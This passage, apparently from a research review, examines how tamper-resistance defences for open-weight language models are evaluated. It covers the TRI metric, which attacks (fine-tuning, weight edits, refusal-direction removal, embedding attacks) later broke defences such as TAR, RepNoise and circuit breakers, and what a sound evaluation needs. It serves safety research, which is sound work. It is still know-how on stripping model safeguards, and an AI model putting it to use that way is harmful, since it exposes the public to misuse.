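Suppose two models both start with 30% on WMDP and 60% on the capability tests. Their initial score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both end the attack with 70% on WMDP and the same capability, for a final score of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A test at the end would rate them equally. But the first model holds out until step 400 and gives way over the last 100 steps, while the second has already given way by step 100. If the score changes evenly between tests, the averages are:

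- first model: (4 × 0.42 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.40
- second model: (0.30 + 4 × 0.18) / 5 = 0.20

The value 0.30 is the average over the 100 steps in which the score falls from 0.42 to 0.18. A defence therefore gets a better TRI if it delays the attacker. That delay may not help much, since an attacker who can run 500 steps ends up with the same model in both cases.

Multiplying by capability stops a useless model from getting a high score, but it also penalises defences that make a model collapse under attack. Suppose a third model begins like the others but collapses by step 100 and then gets 25% on every test. Its score falls to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, and its TRI is 0.21, almost the same as the second model's, although the attacker is left with a model that only guesses. SEAM is designed to cause this kind of collapse, so it would get a low TRI for working as intended. TamperBench handles this case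 better because its utility limit would exclude the collapsed model from the attacker's successes.

*TamperTest* covers 11 models, including three with defences. The table shows five of them.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, undefended | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

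The paper describes LAT as better than the other two defences and the undefended model. But its lead over the undefended model is only 0.005, while changing the attack's batch size moved that model's TRI by 0.022. The comparison also uses Llama 3.1 as the baseline for defences built on Llama 3. These results are therefore no evidence that LAT protects a model against fine-tuning, which is consistent with TamperBench's results.

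Phi-3, an undefended model, ranked first, which shows how much the TRI depends on a model's initial capabilities. A model that is good at general questions and poor at specialised biology will score well without any safeguard. The paper suggests that Phi-3's synthetic training data may explain its result, but doesn't test this.

TAR came last because of its low capability, despite a high average safety score of 0.917. (The paper's text gives its TRI as 0.161 instead of 0.145, which doesn't change its rank.) That safety score means the model answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average capability, 14.4%, was also below what guessing would usually yield. Ignorance alone can't explain scores this low, so the model was probably often failing to give a valid answer, the same fault that TamperBench found in 22% of the TAR model's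 replies. In this test, each such failure on a WMDP question counts as safety.

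## Why defences are tested against too few kinds of attack

Most of the defences described so far did well in their developers' tests and worse in later ones. The table compares the attacks used in these tests, grouped by whether the attacker changes the prompt, changes the embeddings or activations, edits the weights directly, or fine-tunes them.

| Defence | Attacks simulated in training | Attacks in the first evaluation | Attacks that later weakened it |
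|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Prompts (GCG only) | Prompts | Embeddings |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | Embeddings, activations | Prompts; brief fine-tuning in the unlearning tests | Prompts written by people over several turns; fine-tuning |
| Circuit breakers | None | Prompts, embeddings, activations | Embeddings, with a better search; prompts written by people; fine-tuning |
| CRL | Activations, in one version | Prompts, embeddings | Fine-tuning |
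| RepNoise | None | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with other settings |
| TAR | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with other settings; edits |
| SEAM | Fine-tuning (its gradients only) | Fine-tuning; edits, in an appendix | Edits |
| RMU | None | Prompts, fine-tuning | All four families |
| Data filtering | None | Prompts, activations, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, for models of DNA and proteins; disputed for language models |

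In nearly every row, the developers had either left out the later attack or run a weaker form of it. SEAM is a partial exception, because Wang and colleagues tested an edit themselves and reported that it worked.

The later results undermine some of the original claims more than others. Qi and colleagues weakened RepNoise and TAR with fine-tuning, the attack both defences were meant to resist, so the original claims were too strong. The LAT and CRL papers didn't claim that their models would keep refusing after fine-tuning, so the attack's success showed a limit of the defences without contradicting the papers. Circuit breakers had the broadest first evaluation of any refusal defence in the table. Schwinn and Geisler still defeated them with a better search over embeddings, which shows that testing against more families of attack helps little if the attack chosen from each family is weak.

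### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who defended image classifiers had the same problem several years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference whose developers claimed they could resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that were missing, random or too extreme to guide an attack. Inputs that fooled the network still existed, but the usual search couldn't find them. The team defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set for the attacker.

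One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's sudden jumps with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, and accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50% to 0%. The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under the attack they had trained against. The new attack cut that to 30%. The same kind of adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack.

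The adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues was among the nine, and its claims held. Athalye and colleagues note that its developers had already run all the checks they recommend for detecting obfuscated gradients. These checks look for five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attack without access to the weights does better than one with access;
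- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails sometimes;
- random guessing finds successful inputs that the gradient search missed;
- allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

Some results for language models show similar signs. TAP, which needs no access to the weights, succeeded against R2D2 far more often than GCG, which uses gradients. This was reason to suspect that the gap reflected GCG's weakness as a test of R2D2 as well as TAP's strength.

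The list was written to broaden testing, not to prove that a defence works. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as sufficient evidence that a defence did not depend on obfuscated gradients. Some defences that do depend on them show none of the signs, so the list alone is also too narrow a test.

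By 2020, nearly all developers of image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. About a third had done so in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them using only known techniques. Many of the original tests had failed to expose weaknesses because the developers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one.

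In other cases, the attack had the wrong goal. One defence used a separate detector for each type of object to reject suspicious images. An attacker only had to fool the detector for the label that the classifier gave, but the developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors. This wasted much of the change it was allowed to make to the image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one detector at a time, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

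The 12 language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed in October 2025 fit the same pattern. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, whereas most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

### The training attack doubles as the test

A team that simulates an attack during training already has working code for it, and readers will expect the defence to stop it, so the same attack, or a similar one, is a natural choice for the main test. But a good result may show only that the model has adapted to that attack, as R2D2 did to GCG.

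*A Few Steps Further* reports that developers of defences against malicious fine-tuning usually test them against one kind of fine-tuning run, with the loss, optimiser, amount of data and range of settings fixed in advance. Casper and colleagues also note that each method that trains against tampering covers only a narrow class of attacks.

Patching a defence can create the same overlap between the attacks used in training and testing. Tamirisa and colleagues patched TAR by training it on a short version of a two-stage attack, then tested the patch with a longer version of the same attack. By the standard of Athalye and colleagues, the patched model is a new defence and needs to be tested with a new attack designed against it.

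### A full search is expensive

Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing of tampering attacks as computationally prohibitive, so the amount of computation required is also a documented cause of narrow testing. Suppose a team wants to test one defended model with five learning rates, four attack lengths, three datasets, two learning-rate schedules and both full fine-tuning and LoRA, repeating each run with five random seeds. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 1,200 runs. At an hour each, they would occupy one processor for 50 days, and the team would have to start again whenever it changed the defence.

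Even researchers who set out to test defences thoroughly have to economise. *A Few Steps Further* used one random seed per attack, and Hossain and colleagues measured utility on only 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computation.

Limited time and compute explain why a team might try three learning rates instead of ten, but not why it would leave out a whole family of attacks. Some of the missing attacks take little time or compute. Removing the refusal direction requires no training, and Qi and colleagues changed details as ordinary as the order of the examples.

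Developers can also overestimate how much computation a stronger attack needs. One of the image defences in the study by Athalye and colleagues randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers tested it with an attack that covered a small fixed set of these changes, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack by sampling the changes at random, and accuracy fell to zero.

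### Few reasons to break one's own method

Developers choose which attacks to test their defence against, and the defence is easier to present as a success if those attacks fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that developers who have spent months on a defence can easily come to believe in it, especially when standard attacks fail, but that this is when they most need to try to defeat it.

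The claim that these incentives narrow the tests is an inference, because no study cited here measured how hard developers tried to break their own defences or compared papers that report failures with papers that don't. Work on image classifiers offers some indirect support. Almost all the developers in the study by Tramèr and colleagues had tried to attack their own methods, and outsiders with the same tools did better every time. Developers of 12 of the 13 defences then confirmed the results, so dishonesty is unlikely to explain why their own attacks were weaker.

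Mistakes in the attack code may be a more common problem, because a broken attack and a strong defence both produce a low success rate. Developers also have less reason to look for a bug when an attack fails than when their defence does. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that two standard versions of an attack on one image defence had success rates of 8.5% and 32%, a much larger gap than usual. The code omitted a step that keeps the size of each update constant. After they restored that step and used a better attack, accuracy fell to zero on one dataset and below 1% on another. The software fault that affected TAR's first tests was similar.

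Developers do sometimes look for weaknesses in their own methods. Rosati and colleagues published an attack that undoes their SpecDef, and Mazeika and colleagues reported how badly their R2D2 did against TAP. Li and colleagues showed that fine-tuning reverses their RMU, though this result did the developers little harm because they had designed RMU for closed models.

### Separate tests for prompts and fine-tuning

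Defences against prompts and defences against fine-tuning come from partly separate lines of research, and each has its own standard tests. Hossain and colleagues compared the evaluations of TAR, Vaccine, circuit breakers and LAT on three measures of safety and three of utility. None of the safety measures appeared in more than one of the four evaluations. MMLU was the only utility measure that appeared in more than one, for TAR and Vaccine. (LAT's developers also reported MMLU scores, which the comparison leaves out.)

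A team that adopts a standard benchmark also adopts its choice of attacks. HarmBench, for example, covers attacks through prompts but not changes to the weights, so a developer could report complete HarmBench results without learning anything about fine-tuning attacks. Developers of defences against fine-tuning test against changes to the weights but not against prompts. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that attackers must fine-tune a model to teach it harmful behaviour, when the model often has the knowledge already.

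Neither line of research covers other kinds of tampering. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging models, storing weights less precisely, and distillation among the changes that can weaken a model's safety. They write that nobody has yet studied these four as attacks on tamper-resistant models, and that no existing framework covers the full range of tampering.

The differences between the tests are documented, but their effect on what developers choose to test is partly inferred. A researcher may leave out fine-tuning because the usual benchmark doesn't include it, or because the defence was never meant to resist it. In either case, adding a first fine-tuning attack would usually reveal more than adding another prompt attack. Che and colleagues found that models which resist one prompt attack tend to resist the others, while fine-tuning on biology papers followed a different pattern.

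### Treating steps as a budget

Casper and colleagues report that developers often say their models withstand thousands of harmful examples, while tests by other teams support only several hundred steps. The difference between examples and steps explains only part of this gap, because the claim for TAR also fell, from 5,000 steps to hundreds.

Two teams that both count steps may be describing very different attacks. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* had about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or roughly 30,000 tokens per step. The attacks in *A Few Steps Further* had 3,375 steps, with eight short questions and answers in each. The learning rate matters too, since raising it can make a defence that survives 500 steps fail within 70. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort as possible measures of an attack, but the field has no agreed standard.

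A fixed step count can also stop a test too early. *A Few Steps Further* cites a check from Carlini and colleagues, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it becomes more successful. If it does, the original attack was too short to show what the method can achieve. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

The gap between claimed and confirmed resistance is documented. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from confusion over units, short tests or overfitting to the training attack, because nobody has retested all the original claims using one common measure.

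### When a narrow test is enough

Testing a defence against only a few kinds of attack can be reasonable. Carlini and colleagues recommend that every defence come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can tell what result would disprove the claim that the defence works. An attack outside the threat model may reveal something important, but it doesn't refute that claim.

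The limits still have to be realistic. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it can choose any attack after seeing the weights, so a defence that covers only fine-tuning doesn't protect against that person. But an honest user who fine-tunes a model on customer emails won't look for the model's refusal direction, so the same defence could prevent accidents.

To support a claim about accidents, a developer needs to test many ordinary datasets, with the settings that users normally choose and several random seeds, and show that the model still learns the user's task. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, CRL gave modest protection. Its average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, although both averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks. The figures for harmless fine-tuning probably overstate the harm from real accidents, because the search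 picked the most harmful result of 40 runs, which an honest user wouldn't do. They also cover only two kinds of fine-tuning, both on text from books. Not every defence gives such protection, since 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise.

A claim that a defence stops cheap attacks needs different evidence, because the attacker will use whichever method costs least. Suppose a defence raises the cost of fine-tuning away a model's refusals from $5 to $500, while editing the weights still costs $1. The cheapest attack still costs $1, so the defence has added no protection against cheap attacks. The developer would therefore have to estimate the cost of the cheapest successful attack in every family of attacks, even if the defence addresses only one. For instance, a tuned version of Booster stopped a weakened attack on one model but not the full-strength version, which the same attacker could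 easily have run.

Most people don't have to remove a defence themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has modified. A defence that deters most individuals will therefore have little effect unless it also deters the few who share modified models, or unless hosting sites remove the copies. It will also achieve little if an equally capable model without the defence is already available.

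### What a sound evaluation would include

A sound evaluation starts with at least one strong attack from each of the four families, unless the stated threat model excludes a family for a good reason. If a defence relies on the model lacking certain knowledge, the tests should also put documents in the prompt and fine-tune the model on related but permitted material.

At least one of the attacks should be adaptive, meaning that the tester works out what the defence depends on and attacks that. For SEAM, this could mean avoiding gradients on harmful text, and for a defence that makes fine-tuning unstable, it could mean looking for a stable way to train. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no program can do this automatically. They compared their attacks with AutoAttack, a leading automated tool, on four defences that both had tested. Their attacks succeeded completely on two defences where AutoAttack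 succeeded only partly.

The same limit applies to TamperBench, which searches for the best settings of each attack but doesn't redesign the attack for each defence. A model that fails such a benchmark is vulnerable, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks that weren't tested. Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A common benchmark would make this harder, though developers could still tune a defence to pass it.

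The tester then has to search over settings and lengthen each attack until further training stops helping. Running the same attacks on the undefended model shows whether they work. For each attack, the tester should report the number of steps, examples and tokens, the computing time and the approximate price, so that others can compare them.

Repeated runs matter because a few failures are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, since an attack with that rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). After 30 failures in 30 runs, the corresponding limit is about 10%. These figures assume that the runs differ only by chance, so they don't apply to other settings or other attacks.

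Combining the results also takes some care. Suppose attack A succeeds on requests 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B on requests 4 to 7. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 70%. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each input by the best attack on it. If s(a, x) is 1 when attack a succeeds on request x and 0 otherwise, the two ways of scoring are:

- best single attack: max over a of [ average over x of s(a, x) ], which is 40% here
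- best attack for each request: average over x of [ max over a of s(a, x) ], which is 70%

The lower figure is more relevant to someone who wants to upload one modified model, and the higher figure to someone who can keep several and try each request on all of them. A tester who reports the higher figure also has to check the successes, because more attempts give the judge more chances to count a failure as a success.

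All of these results need a utility limit, which should include a test of the skills that the attacker wants.

Finally, people who didn't build the defence should attack it, because they are less likely to share its developers' assumptions or to stop at the first failed attack. Outsiders can do this properly only if the developers release the defended weights and the code, as they did for TAR and RepNoise. If the weights are too dangerous to publish, the developers could give selected testers private access and agree in advance to publish the results.

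### Why no general guarantee exists

Even an evaluation with all these parts can't prove that a defence is secure, however many attacks it includes. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to show that every possible attack fails, because an attacker needs only one that works. Tramèr and colleagues make a related point, which they call an informal "no-free-lunch theorem". For any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust.

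Random testing doesn't solve the problem either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. The worst case is the maximum loss over all allowed changes, which is usually impractical to compute exactly.

Developers of some image classifiers can prove that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. Such a proof needs a limit on what the attacker may change, and open weights have no natural limit. If a defended model has the same architecture as its undefended version, some set of weight changes will turn it into that version, so no guarantee can cover every possible change. An attacker may not know which changes to make, but Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough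 data can undo any model's safeguards.

A guarantee would therefore have to limit the attacker, and the obvious limits don't work well. Distance between weights is a poor measure of effort, because rescaling can change the weights greatly with almost no work. A limit on the number of training steps has the problems that Rosati and colleagues found. A limit on money or data would be closer to what matters in practice, but nobody knows how to derive such a limit from the weights, and prices fall as hardware and training methods improve.

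Defining harm is another obstacle. A proof about image classification can use the correct label, but a proof about a chatbot would need an exact rule for which answers are dangerous. Researchers currently use automatic judges to decide this, and different judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same answers.
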